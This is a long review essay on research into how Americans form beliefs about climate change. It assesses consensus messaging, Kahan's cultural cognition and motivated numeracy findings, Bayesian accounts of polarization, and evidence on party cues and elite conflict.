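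The participants were volunteers recruited online, and 68% had a university degree. They already put scientific agreement at about 85% on average, so their estimates needed less correction than a typical population's would. Telling them the second figure, 88%, did not increase their belief that climate change is a crisis, their worry or their support for action. Većkalov and colleagues suggest this may be because people had already guessed the figure fairly accurately, or because 88% leaves too much room for dissent to be persuasive. The second possibility would matter in any field, including AI, where experts agree less than climate scientists do.

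A replication in China, *The Gateway Belief Model* (2025), was more favourable to the theory. In a national sample of 1,506 people, the message raised perceived consensus, support for public action and both beliefs about warming. The results supported only part of the predicted chain, but changes in perceived consensus were associated with support for specific government policies and intentions to act, which the American experiments had not measured. The message corrected estimates of the consensus most among people who felt less affected by warming.

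### What the experiments show when combined

*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. On average, a single message about the scientific consensus raised perceived consensus by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the scientific facts by 0.12. Results for climate change and genetically modified food were very similar.

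Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States*, analyzed 76 experiments on climate messages of all kinds, with about 76,000 participants. The average effect on attitudes was 0.08, and the 20 experiments that used consensus messages averaged 0.09. No type of message did significantly better than the others. Većkalov and colleagues note that this analysis found no effect on support for public action. Consensus messaging therefore works about as well as the other messages researchers have tried on Americans, all of which have small effects.

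Rode, Remshard and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model*, were the first to test the full chain across several studies, using nine that qualified, with 12,975 participants. The team included van der Linden. The model fitted the data well, and the message had significant effects at each step of the chain, including on support for action.

This finding may be compatible with the 27-country test, in which Većkalov and colleagues directly compared support for action between people who had and had not seen the message. Their estimate was 0.02, with a margin of error from −0.03 to 0.08 that includes the 0.05 calculated above for the American replication. The 2025 analysis instead estimated the effect passed along the chain. This method makes a small effect easier to detect but relies on the causal assumption that Kahan rejects. The evidence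 suggests that one consensus message increases support for action very slightly or not at all.

### Conservatives and the claim of backfire

A message backfires if it pushes people further from the position it was meant to promote. Kahan's theory of cultural cognition gives a reason to expect this from the 97% figure, since a conservative might treat it as an attack from the other side.

At the first step of the chain, the message tends to change conservatives' estimates of scientific agreement more than liberals'. In the 2019 replication, conservatives raised their estimates more, but they also had more room to do so because they started at 62%, compared with 76% for liberals. In the 27-country test, people on the right and people with little trust in climate scientists also corrected their estimates more. But in the American data, the message did not affect conservatives' own beliefs, worry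 and support for action any more strongly than liberals'.

A few experiments have found that telling people scientists agree can backfire. Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) reported that the message reduced acceptance of human-caused warming among Americans with strong free-market views. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that Cook and Lewandowsky, working with Ullrich Ecker, did not find the effect again in a larger American sample. Kahan cites an experiment by Bolsen and Druckman in which the message backfired among politically sophisticated Republicans, although every partisan group raised its estimate of scientific agreement.

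Other researchers have looked for reactance, in which people who sense an attempt to persuade them become irritated and silently argue back. Ma and colleagues (2019) found it among climate sceptics who were Republicans or independents, and linked it to lower support for climate policy. Van der Linden and colleagues disputed the finding, though they found that conservatives considered the message more manipulative than liberals did. Chinn and Hart (2021) then tested both teams' study designs and found reactance, mostly among Republicans.

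Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, asked whether that irritation makes the message backfire. They reanalyzed the 20 consensus experiments from the earlier meta-analysis, with 19,200 participants, and separated the results by politics. The average effect on climate attitudes was 0.11 for liberals, 0.08 for moderates and 0.06 for conservatives. The margin of error for conservatives runs from almost exactly zero to 0.13, which is hard to reconcile with an average backfire of any size. The gap between conservatives and liberals could easily be due to chance, though with only 20 experiments the analysis could have missed a real difference. Rode and colleagues conclude that conservatives may resist the message without moving away from it. A small group could still move away without this showing in the average.

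Telling people that scientists agree won't do much to close the partisan gap if it moves both sides slightly in the same direction. Van Stekelenburg led another study that tried to improve the message by explaining what a scientific consensus is before stating what most scientists think. According to Newswise's *Understanding scientific consensus may correct misperceptions about GMOs but not climate change*, this changed mistaken beliefs about genetically modified food but worked less well on climate change.

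### Contradiction, inoculation and decay

Outside an experiment, people who hear the 97% figure also hear others deny it. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* reports a 2017 experiment that paired the consensus message with a real petition claiming that no consensus exists. The petition largely cancelled the message's effect on participants' estimates of scientific agreement. Some participants first received an inoculation, a warning that they were about to see a misleading claim. These warnings preserved up to two-thirds of the effect.

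*The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed two experiments, with 207 and 755 Americans, to test whether misinformation reduces support for action through the same chain of beliefs. Misinformation lowered estimates of scientific agreement in both experiments. It also lowered belief that climate change is happening, though by less (PsyPost, *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model*). Lower estimates went along with weaker belief in human causes, less worry and less support for action, but the indirect effects were statistically significant only in the larger experiment. The pattern of direct effects also differed from the original model's. The reanalysis supports the view that doubts about the consensus do some harm, but it has the same weakness as the 2015 study, because neither randomly assigned the beliefs in the middle of the chain.

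Time may weaken the message's effect more than contradiction does. Almost all the effects described so far were measured minutes after people read the message. Deryugina and Shurchkov (2016) surveyed their participants again after six months. As Kahan recounts, the consensus message had at first made people think it more likely that humans are causing climate change, but it had not raised support for climate policies. By then, their answers no longer differed significantly from those they had given before the message.

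In *Time and Skeptical Opinion Content Erode the Effects of Science Coverage on Climate Beliefs and Attitudes*, Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022) found something similar with news articles. They surveyed the same Americans in four waves and randomly varied what they read. Articles about climate science made people's beliefs more accurate and raised support for government action, even among Republicans. Both gains faded by later waves, and reading sceptical opinion pieces also reduced them. Such articles are closer to what a campaign could hope to place in newspapers than a bare statement of the 97% figure is.

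Shorter follow-ups are more encouraging. In *Combatting Climate Change Misinformation*, Maertens, Anseel and van der Linden (2020) still found effects of both the consensus message and the inoculation after a week. But a week is short for a campaign that hopes to influence an election or a vote in Congress, and repetition may be the only way to maintain the effect.

It is hard to judge from the polls whether repeating the message works. Kahan points out that climate campaigners had publicized the consensus for more than a decade. In 2014, only 12% of Americans put scientific agreement at 90% or higher, according to van der Linden and colleagues. In a 2020 poll that Rode and colleagues cite, about 20% did. Van der Linden and colleagues blame misinformation for the slow progress. They cite state surveys in which awareness of the consensus and belief in human-caused warming rose together over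 six years, though this could have happened for many reasons. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who blame human activity for warming has barely risen since 2003, so a large effect on the country as a whole is unlikely.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

A useful next experiment would repeat the message for several months, as a campaign would, let participants encounter the usual counter-claims in between, and question them again after six months and after a year. Another survey that measures opinion minutes after a single message would add little. Van der Linden and colleagues have themselves called for tests in real-world settings and studies of how the effect decays.

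Such an experiment would also need to measure support for specific policies and what participants actually do. People can agree that more should be done about climate change without committing to anything, so researchers could ask about a particular carbon tax or power line. They could also check whether participants act, for example by writing to a representative. Stated intentions are a poor substitute because far fewer Americans contact officials about global warming than say they would.

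The study would need about 6,300 people in each group, twice as many as in the 2019 replication, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations in a simple comparison. Questioning everyone beforehand would reduce that number, but losing participants over a year would raise it. To test the chain itself, researchers would have to give some groups messages that change their worry about climate change or their belief that humans cause it, without mentioning scientists. If support for action rose in those groups, that would provide the experimental evidence that the later links in the gateway model now lack.

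## Whether people judge evidence by what their group believes

*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) reports evidence against the information deficit model, which holds that people reject climate science because they lack knowledge of it. If the model were right, the people who know the most science would worry most about climate change, and the two political sides would move closer together as their knowledge grew. Neither prediction held in a representative sample of 1,540 Americans.

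Participants rated the risk from climate change on a scale of 0 to 10. They also answered questions on basic science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and 14 word problems that measured numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. People with higher scores were slightly less worried. Concern had a correlation of −0.05 with scientific knowledge and −0.09 with numeracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

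Those averages combine two opposite trends. People with higher scores were slightly more concerned if they held egalitarian, community-minded values (a correlation of 0.08), and slightly less concerned if they held hierarchical, individualistic values (−0.12). The divide was therefore widest among people who were best at science and mathematics. Views on nuclear power showed the same pattern, and the partisan gap in Pew's 2026 survey also widened with education.

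But the trends are very weak. A correlation of −0.12 means scores account for less than 2% of the variation in concern within the hierarchical, individualistic group. The two groups were more than four points apart, at 3.15 and 7.4. The study is good evidence that general ignorance of science does not cause the divide, but weaker evidence that knowledge makes it worse. It also tested knowledge of physics and biology, so it cannot show what people would think if they learned more about the climate.

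### Values and the incentive to conform

Kahan's theory of cultural cognition predicts that people's values will explain their view of a risk better than their knowledge does. He and his colleagues measure values by asking people whether they agree or disagree with statements on two scales. One scale runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism and includes a statement that society must dramatically reduce inequalities of wealth, race and sex. The other runs from individualism to communitarianism and includes a statement that government should limit people's choices for the good of society. In the 2012 study, people who scored in the top half on both scales counted as hierarchical individualists, and those who scored in the bottom half on both counted as egalitarian communitarians.

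According to the theory, hierarchical individualists admire commerce and industry and sense that accepting an environmental danger would justify restricting both. Egalitarian communitarians blame industry for inequality, so they readily believe that it is dangerous. These values only partly overlap with party affiliation. The average member of each group was an independent who leaned towards one party, yet the groups differed more over climate risk than party and ideology would predict even for conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats.

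Kahan attributes the link between values and beliefs to identity-protective reasoning, in which people judge evidence in ways that protect their standing in a group they value. Kahan and colleagues suggest that an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who admits to worrying about the climate might lose friends, and so might an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax.

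Judging evidence by what one's group believes can be rational for each person but harmful for everyone. In an invented example, a town of 10,000 people votes on a flood wall that would save each of them $5,000. If one vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the result, judging the flood risk correctly is worth about $5 to a voter. If all her friends think the risk is a myth, and disagreeing would lose her goodwill she values at $100, she does better to believe what they believe. But if everyone does this, the town rejects the wall, and each resident keeps $100 of goodwill but loses $5,000. Kahan and colleagues call this result a "tragedy of the risk-perception commons".

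The calculation assumes that the voter counts only her own savings. If she cared as much about her neighbours as about herself, a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving the town $50 million would be worth $50,000 to her, and she would have a strong reason to get the answer right. Kahan and colleagues think people respond to these incentives unconsciously, and in 2012 they offered this as a provisional explanation that needed experiments.

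### Which scientists count as experts

For an experiment in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman invented several scientists with doctorates and posts at leading universities. Participants saw a scientist's photograph and career history, read an extract from his book, and said whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. The researchers varied only the extract, in which the scientist wrote either that human-caused climate change was well established and dangerous or that the evidence was still too weak to tell.

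Hierarchical individualists were much more likely to accept the scientist as an expert when he expressed doubt, while egalitarian communitarians were much more likely to accept him when he warned of danger. The same happened with nuclear waste and concealed handguns. People who count only scientists they agree with as experts will always find that most experts share their view, which is why Kahan expects little from consensus messages. But later experiments with the 97% message do not fit his explanation well, since conservatives who read it raised their estimates of scientific agreement at least as much as liberals did.

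### The motivated numeracy experiment

Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, use "motivated reasoning" to mean reasoning in which the wish to reach a particular conclusion outweighs the wish to be accurate. Identity-protective reasoning is the kind in which people want a particular conclusion because of the group they belong to. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, proposed that people who are good with numbers are more prone to it, because they are better at finding support for what their group already thinks.

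They gave 1,111 Americans a small table of invented results. Some participants learned how patients' rashes had changed with and without a new skin cream. Others learned how crime had changed in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. One handgun version, which *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* works through, had these numbers:

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Total | Share with a decrease |
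|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities that banned concealed handguns | 223 | 75 | 298 | 75 ÷ 298 = 25% |
| Cities that did not | 107 | 21 | 128 | 21 ÷ 128 = 16% |

The correct method is to compare the shares in the last column, which participants had to calculate. Crime fell in 25% of the cities with a ban and 16% of those without, so a decrease was more likely in cities with a ban. Most people take a shortcut. Some look only at the top row and see that crime rose in more of the cities with a ban than it fell in (223 against 75). Others look only at the first column and see more increases with a ban than without one (223 against 107). Both shortcuts lead people to conclude that bans raise crime. In the other version, the researchers swapped the two column headings, which reversed both the correct answer and the one people reach by a shortcut.

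Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. On the skin cream version, liberals and conservatives did about equally well. On the handgun version, people did better when the correct answer suited their politics, and this advantage was larger for more numerate people. Kahan and colleagues estimated it at 25 percentage points for people who had answered three numeracy questions correctly and 45 points for those who had answered seven. Their explanation is that numerate people check the shares only when they dislike the quick answer.

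The 20-point difference between those two estimates has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 4 to 36 points. Only about a tenth of participants answered seven or more numeracy questions correctly, so roughly 55 such people saw a handgun problem, which is a small sample for a claim about how intelligent people reason.

### Attempts to repeat it

Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, repeated the experiment after publicly recording their plan, which prevents researchers from choosing an analysis because they like its result. Later papers disagree about what the replication showed. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, which shares Persson as an author, write that it found no evidence that numeracy increases bias. A later American study lists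 its results as mixed. Either way, the replication did not confirm the original finding.

Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, had already failed to find the numeracy effect, although they found that people were biased in general. When they made participants consider competing interpretations of the numbers before answering, the more numerate were more likely to choose the correct one even when it contradicted their beliefs. Kahan and Peters replied to such early failures to find the effect that small samples of volunteers do not represent the American public well enough to reveal it.

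Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand designed the study in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023) to meet that objection. They used a nationally representative panel of 2,355 Americans, twice the original number, and checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. They kept the numbers in the table but spread participants across five topics, including gun control, immigration and taxation. More numerate people did better by the same amount whether or not the correct answer suited their politics. On gun control, the original topic, the less numerate half were 19 points more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics, while the more numerate half were only 2 points more accurate. This is the reverse of the original pattern, though the difference could be due to chance.

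Stagnaro and colleagues did find bias. Overall, people were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. That advantage was still about 8 points after the researchers accounted for each person's prior beliefs about the policy's effects.

Results from other countries vary with the topic. *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) found that more numerate people in Sweden were less biased about refugees and crime but more biased about gender quotas. A 45-second time limit had no effect on bias. On climate change, Stagnaro and colleagues cite one independent team that found the numeracy effect in Australia. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024) found that people judged two invented studies by whether they agreed with them. More numerate people judged the two more evenly, but the results were inconclusive on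 whether numeracy changed how strongly people's attitudes biased their judgements.

Much of the bias may come from the difficulty of the problem. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, asked Britons to work out from a table whether support for extremism had risen or fallen in German towns that allowed more Muslim prayer rooms. People with less authoritarian views gave the right answer 71% of the time when support had fallen and 52% when it had risen. People with more authoritarian views showed the opposite tendency. Numeracy did not increase the bias. A written explanation of the calculation helped only slightly, but in a second experiment with about 1,000 people, printing the percentages in the table reduced the bias substantially.

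Many people seem to fall back on what they already believe when they find a calculation too tedious, and to accept an unwelcome answer if they can see it at a glance. There is reason for caution about the British results, because the more authoritarian participants' accuracy also differed by more than 30 points between two versions of the skin-cream problem, where politics should not matter. This suggests that chance had a large influence on groups of this size.

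### How honest people can move apart

Even the bias that does replicate may not be motivated. In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019), Druckman and McGrath argue that most of the evidence could be explained equally well by people wanting to be accurate but starting from different beliefs and trusting different sources. In the usual model of accurate reasoning, which is Bayesian, a person compares how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false, and changes her belief according to the ratio.

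Suppose two honest people, Ann and Ben, are unsure whether warming is already damaging harvests in their region. Ann thinks it 60% likely and Ben 40%. Both read a report based on one small study that found damage. Ann thinks the author is a neutral scientist who ran one study and published whatever it showed. Ben thinks the author is a campaigner who searched for the strongest evidence available, so the small study suggests to him that the campaigner could find nothing better.

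| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in damage before reading | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of such a report if there is damage | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of such a report if there is none | 30% | 80% |
| Calculation | (0.6 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) | (0.4 × 0.4) ÷ (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8) |
| Belief in damage after reading | 75% | 25% |

Ann and Ben began 20 points apart and are now 50 points apart, although neither wants a particular answer. If both learned that the author was neutral, Ben would rise to 57% and Ann would stay at 75%. If both learned that he was a campaigner, Ann would fall to 43% and Ben would stay at 25%. Once they agree about the source, the report moves them both in the same direction from where they started and leaves them about as far apart as they were at first.

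The same reasoning can explain why people reject experts who disagree with them. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that climate change is dangerous. She thinks half of all scientists with good credentials are real experts, who are right 90% of the time, and the rest are right half the time. She would therefore expect a real expert to deny the danger 18% of the time and the others to deny it 50% of the time. If a scientist denies it, she should put the chance that he is a real expert at 18 ÷ (18 + 50), or 26%. If he affirms it, the figure is 62%. Someone equally sure that climate change is not dangerous would reverse these judgements, so the 2011 experiment would produce this kind of divide even if nobody cared what their friends thought.

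Kahan responds on his Cultural Cognition Project website that the link between people's earlier beliefs and the weight they give new evidence can be spurious, because ideology shapes both. A reader might distrust a report's author because the report is unwelcome, in which case motive still affects the reader's judgment, but at an earlier step. Or the reader might have learned to distrust such authors from people who have usually been right about other things, which would be reasonable even if those people are wrong about this. Experiments that only compare the answers of liberals and conservatives cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

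The two explanations lead to different predictions about the effect of reasoning skill. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand showed people political information, then compared their resulting beliefs with those that unbiased Bayesian reasoning would have produced. Better analytical thinkers ended up closer to the Bayesian answer, and there was little evidence that their skill magnified political bias. Like the replications, this counts against the idea that clever people mainly use their ability to defend their side.

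### Partisans usually move in the same direction

Experiments seldom find that unwelcome facts leave people unmoved or push them the other way, as they often should if protecting a group identity were the main influence on how people respond to facts. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, corrected politicians' false claims on 52 issues in front of more than 10,000 participants and found no correction that made people believe the claim more. Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, analysed many survey experiments and found that people on opposite sides usually change their views in the same direction and by similar amounts. The experiments with consensus messages and climate news articles are broadly consistent with these findings.

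This rules out a strong version of identity protection, in which partisans cannot learn anything their group dislikes. A weaker version is still possible, because people could move in the right direction while giving unwelcome evidence too little weight. Parallel movement also doesn't resolve Kahan's main worry, that the public fails to converge on the best evidence.

### Separating motive from prior belief

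To show that motive affects how people judge evidence, an experiment needs evidence that an unbiased person's prior beliefs would give her no reason to trust or distrust. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, constructed such evidence by asking participants factual questions with numerical answers and having each person give a figure she thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A source that might be reliable or unreliable then told her the true answer was higher or lower than her figure.

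Each participant in Thaler's experiment believed that a reliable source had a 50% chance of saying "higher". An unreliable source had the same chance, so the message contained no information about which kind of source it came from. A Bayesian would therefore trust the source exactly as much as before, whatever her politics. Thaler found that people instead trusted a source more when its message pointed towards the answer their party prefers, on climate change as well as on immigration, crime and guns. Differences in prior belief cannot easily explain this, so at least some political reasoning is motivated.

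People may resist evidence for reasons other than keeping their standing in a group. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that a coffee drinker may resist bad news about coffee because she enjoys drinking it. A person might likewise resist bad news about the climate because it is frightening or because she likes being right.

Researchers can study motives more directly by assigning them at random. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, compared people's beliefs when they would earn more if one state of the world were true with their beliefs when both states paid the same. Most participants weighed several explanations of the evidence, as a Bayesian would, and the money had almost no effect on their beliefs. A substantial minority picked the single explanation that fitted best, and their belief in the profitable state rose by about 8 points. This suggests that the same motive can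 affect people very differently depending on how they reason, though a laboratory payment is a poor proxy for wanting one's friends' approval.

A better test of Kahan's theory would use Thaler's questions about climate change and vary who sees the answers. Researchers would recruit people through churches, unions or workplaces and tell a random half that other members would see their answers by name. The rest would answer in private. If people reason to protect their standing, those who expect an audience should trust agreeable messages more than those who answer in private. If the bias were equally strong in private, some other motive would be a better explanation. Because an audience may also change what people say without changing what they believe, everyone would then bet real money in private on whether each message was true.

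## Whether parties and organized campaigns divided the American public

Kahan's theory explains why people hold to their group's position on climate change, but not how Democrats and Republicans came to have opposing positions. Brulle blames politicians and organized opponents of climate policy, while Merkley and Stecula think Republicans were reacting against leading Democrats. Politicians may also have followed voters who already disagreed about regulation. The order of events helps narrow down these explanations.

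### Politicians took sides before voters did

Climate change became a national issue in the summer of 1988, during the worst American drought in 50 years. George H. W. Bush, then the Republican candidate for president, promised to counter the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Members of his administration opposed a climate treaty in 1989, but in 1992 he signed one and the Senate approved it. *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* (Egan and Mullin, 2023) reports that voters in both parties responded in similar ways when the issue first drew political attention. *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980*, from the American Institute of Physics, describes how companies and conservatives spent large sums to cast doubt on the danger. Even so, Gallup found in 1997 that Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to say the effects of warming had begun.

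The best evidence on whether party leaders or the public divided first comes from late 1997. On October 6, President Bill Clinton's administration began a campaign for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases, and many prominent Republicans responded with scepticism. *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming* (Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, 2000) reports surveys of 688 Americans just before the campaign and a new sample of 725 after it. Overall public opinion hardly changed, but the views of strong Democrats and strong Republicans diverged. The figures below come from the researchers' summary, Resources' *American Opinion on Global Warming*.

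| Share who say that | Strong Democrats: before / after | Strong Republicans: before / after | Gap in points: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| warming has been happening | 72% / 86% | 68% / 69% | 4 / 17 |
| warming will happen in future | 75% / 76% | 67% / 55% | 8 / 21 |
| government should limit air pollution by business | 88% / 93% | 84% / 80% | 4 / 13 |
| countries that receive US aid should have to cut pollution | 74% / 84% | 67% / 70% | 7 / 14 |

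Here the politicians disagreed first and the voters followed within months. The partisan gap on whether warming had been happening grew from 1 point to 20 among people who said they knew little about the subject, and only from 9 to 11 among those who said they knew more. One would expect this if people without a firm opinion adopt their party's. But the samples were small. If strong Democrats and strong Republicans each made up a sixth of those surveyed, the 13-point growth in the first row has a margin of error of about 16 points.

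The rows also differ in which party moved. Almost all the change in the first row came from Democrats, who moved towards their own president's position, while the change in the second came from Republicans, who moved away from that position.

### Gore, cap-and-trade and Trump

President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, but his party was not united. Republican Senator John McCain sponsored a bill to cap emissions in 2003 and promised a cap when he ran for president in 2008. Between the bill and that campaign, Al Gore, who had championed Kyoto as vice president, released *An Inconvenient Truth*. Michael Shellenberger and Ted Nordhaus argued in an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group, that the film contributed to partisan polarization.

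The timing only partly supports this charge. Between 1997 and 2008, the share of Democrats who told Gallup that the effects of warming had begun rose by 30 points, while the share of Republicans fell by 6. If Gore widened the gap in those years, he did so mainly by persuading Democrats or drawing worried people to his party. Leifeld and Fisher (2025) report in *Up and Down With… Polarisation?* that the debate in Congress was less polarized in 2007 and 2008 than in the two years before. Gore's critics could reply that Republican concern would have risen too if someone else had made the film, and the polls can't rule that out.

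Republican belief fell by another 13 points after 2008. In June 2009 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited total emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Only eight Republicans voted for it, and it did not pass the Senate. Candidates from the Tea Party, a conservative movement hostile to taxes and federal regulation, did well in the 2010 elections, and the credibility of climate science again became a focus of dispute.

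It is harder to say whether politicians or voters led in these years. In 2010 Republican voters in South Carolina ousted Bob Inglis, a congressman who had proposed a carbon tax, and his defeat gave his colleagues a reason to follow their voters. The country was also coming out of a deep recession, and people may worry less about the climate when they fear for their jobs.

Pew's surveys already showed a wide gap between the parties in 2016, before Donald Trump took office, so he could not have caused the division. His decisions to leave the Paris Agreement, in 2017 and again in 2025, may have helped keep the parties apart.

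### Measuring politicians' influence over time

*Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) compared changes in public concern between 2002 and 2010 with other changes over the same period. The state of the economy and signals from politicians had the largest effects, while extreme weather had no effect. The model explained nearly 80% of the variation in concern, according to Columbia University's State of the Planet (2012).

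Carmichael and Brulle later extended the analysis to 2013, using 74 surveys. They measured politicians' signals by scoring congressional press releases for or against climate science and climate action. These signals still mattered, but this time the weather did too. They caution that 52 quarters of data are too few for firm conclusions about cause, and that their model probably contains too many variables for that amount of data. Such a model can fit past data closely even if some of its assumed causes are wrong.

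Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of climate scepticism from 1986 to 2014 and used software to analyse news coverage. Democratic messages appeared more often than Republican denial, and changes in scepticism, including among Republicans, were associated especially with Democratic messages.

This fits their theory of a Republican backlash, but Democrats talk about the climate most when a treaty or bill is at stake, which is also when Republican politicians and industry advertisers have most reason to attack the proposal. A count of Democratic messages may therefore reflect the intensity of the whole dispute. Merkley and Stecula recognized that such data cannot establish the cause, and also ran an experiment that showed party cues to 3,000 Americans recruited online. They interpreted the results as further evidence that people react to the opposing party.

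### Experiments with party cues

Other experiments leave little doubt that party cues affect support for climate policies. *Elite influence on public attitudes about climate policy* (Van Boven and Sherman, 2021) describes one about a carbon tax on the ballot in Washington State in 2016. The proposal had real supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could vary which ones they mentioned without lying. Democrats and Republicans differed more when they read that Democrats supported the tax and Republicans opposed it than when they read the reverse. In similar experiments, people preferred policies that their own party's politicians had proposed, whether cap-and-trade schemes or carbon taxes.

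Van Boven and Sherman think politicians have this influence because voters treat them as a guide to what people like themselves believe. Participants exaggerated how strongly ordinary members of each party opposed the other party's proposals, and their estimates of that opposition accounted for their own support. Estimates for a participant's own party mattered more than those for the other party, which is some evidence against the backlash theory, although the researchers randomly assigned the politicians' positions but not the estimates.

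The Green New Deal, a set of climate and economic proposals, shows how hard it is to detect a backlash outside an experiment. In 2018 its components had support in both parties. As Democrats such as Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez endorsed it, Republican opposition grew, most among viewers of the conservative channel Fox News. Those viewers may have been reacting against Ocasio-Cortez or following the presenters who criticized her.

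Support for a policy is probably easier to change than belief in a physical fact. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compared beliefs about climate change and evolution, two subjects on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more sceptical about climate change, but no more sceptical about evolution. Political messages about the climate could produce that difference, but general distrust of science would not.

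Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, likewise found in Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 that people seem to divide by party only as they learn their leaders' positions. The 1997 surveys, in which people who knew little changed their views most, don't necessarily contradict this. They measured knowledge of global warming, and a strong partisan can know very little about the climate and still know what the president thinks of it.

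### Solution aversion

Voters might also doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy. Campbell and Kay tested this effect, which they call solution aversion, in four studies (*Solution Aversion*, 2014). In Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), Campbell said, "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." In one study, participants read a scientific projection of future warming and then a speech about how the United States should respond. According to the Niskanen Center, one version of the speech said the country could profit by leading the world in green technology, and the other called for restrictive emissions policies. Among Republicans, 55% agreed with the climate science after the first speech and 22% after the second. Liberals can react the same way. In a study about crime, supporters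 of gun control became more sceptical of a problem when they disliked the remedy.

A difference of 33 points is suspiciously large. If belief follows a bell curve, the difference is about 0.9 standard deviations, ten times the average effect Rode and colleagues found for consensus messages. Effects this large often shrink when other researchers repeat the experiment. The speeches also differed in more than the remedy, since one promised profits and the other restrictions.

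Campbell told VICE News that the effect is "about ideology not about party membership". The experiment cannot establish this, because Republicans associate regulation with Democrats and may have taken the second speech as a party cue. In a better test, politicians from each party would propose each remedy, and researchers would then ask people whether they believe in the problem.

Solution aversion also explains opinion in 1997 poorly. After Clinton's campaign, 80% of strong Republicans still wanted the government to limit air pollution by business, so they did not object to regulation as such. Solution aversion fits later years better. *Polarizing Climate Politics in America* (Fisher, Galli Robertson and colleagues, 2018) found high polarization in Washington over the choice of policy instrument and the federal government's role in regulating carbon dioxide. Familiarity with a policy may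 reduce resistance to it. *Getting Warmer* (Krosnick, Malka and Yeager) reports that support for cap-and-trade rose only when people heard that such a scheme had already worked under the Clean Air Act.

### Conflict that rises and falls

If politicians divided the public, it matters whether their own division is permanent. Leifeld and Fisher distinguish an "intrinsic" view, in which politicians' beliefs have moved steadily apart, from an "instrumental" one, in which politicians play up their differences when it helps them rally supporters. They analysed 1,150 testimonies to Congress and 5,256 newspaper articles from Ohio, Florida, Nevada and North Carolina, mostly from 2013 to early 2017. For each statement, they recorded whether the speaker accepted or rejected one of nine beliefs, such as a claim about climate science or the economy. Week by week, they then built a network showing which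 organizations agreed and which clashed, and calculated how closely it resembled two equal camps, each united internally and opposed to the other.

Polarization in Congress peaked between May and September 2015, during the fight over President Obama's Clean Power Plan to cut emissions from power stations. It then declined and was low in the summer of 2016, despite the presidential election. Most peaks coincided with political disputes, and few with storms or scientific reports. Leifeld and Fisher conclude that politicians intensify conflict when they have an opponent to blame.

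The rise and fall is partly a product of the measure, which gives a higher score when more organizations take part, even if they disagree no more sharply than before. Leifeld and Fisher defend this by arguing that mobilizing people is part of polarization. They also matched events to peaks by eye, and they counted the Paris Agreement as a domestic political event because Obama helped bring it about. Counting it as an outside event would have weakened the pattern they reported. *Time to Wake Up* (Guber, Bohr and Dunlap, 2021), a study of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, did find that the climate agenda there responds to news stories and external events.

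The study also measured what people said in public. Leifeld and Fisher acknowledge that politicians may hold fixed or even diverging beliefs and voice them only when it is useful. A lull in Congress does not seem to bring voters back together, since the gap Pew measures has stayed wide throughout the past decade.

### What the denial campaign achieved

In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula argue that there is little evidence that the campaign to deny climate science directly reached or influenced the public. News coverage from October to December 1997 supports them. Krosnick and colleagues found that 61% of newspaper stories and 79% of television stories on global warming included someone asserting that it exists, while only 15% and 8% included someone doubting it. But they did not count talk radio or paid business advertisements. George Marshall, who founded Climate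 Outreach, replies in the same debate that a confident performer with a good story will always persuade more people than a nervous scientist, so a count of messages understates what denial can do.

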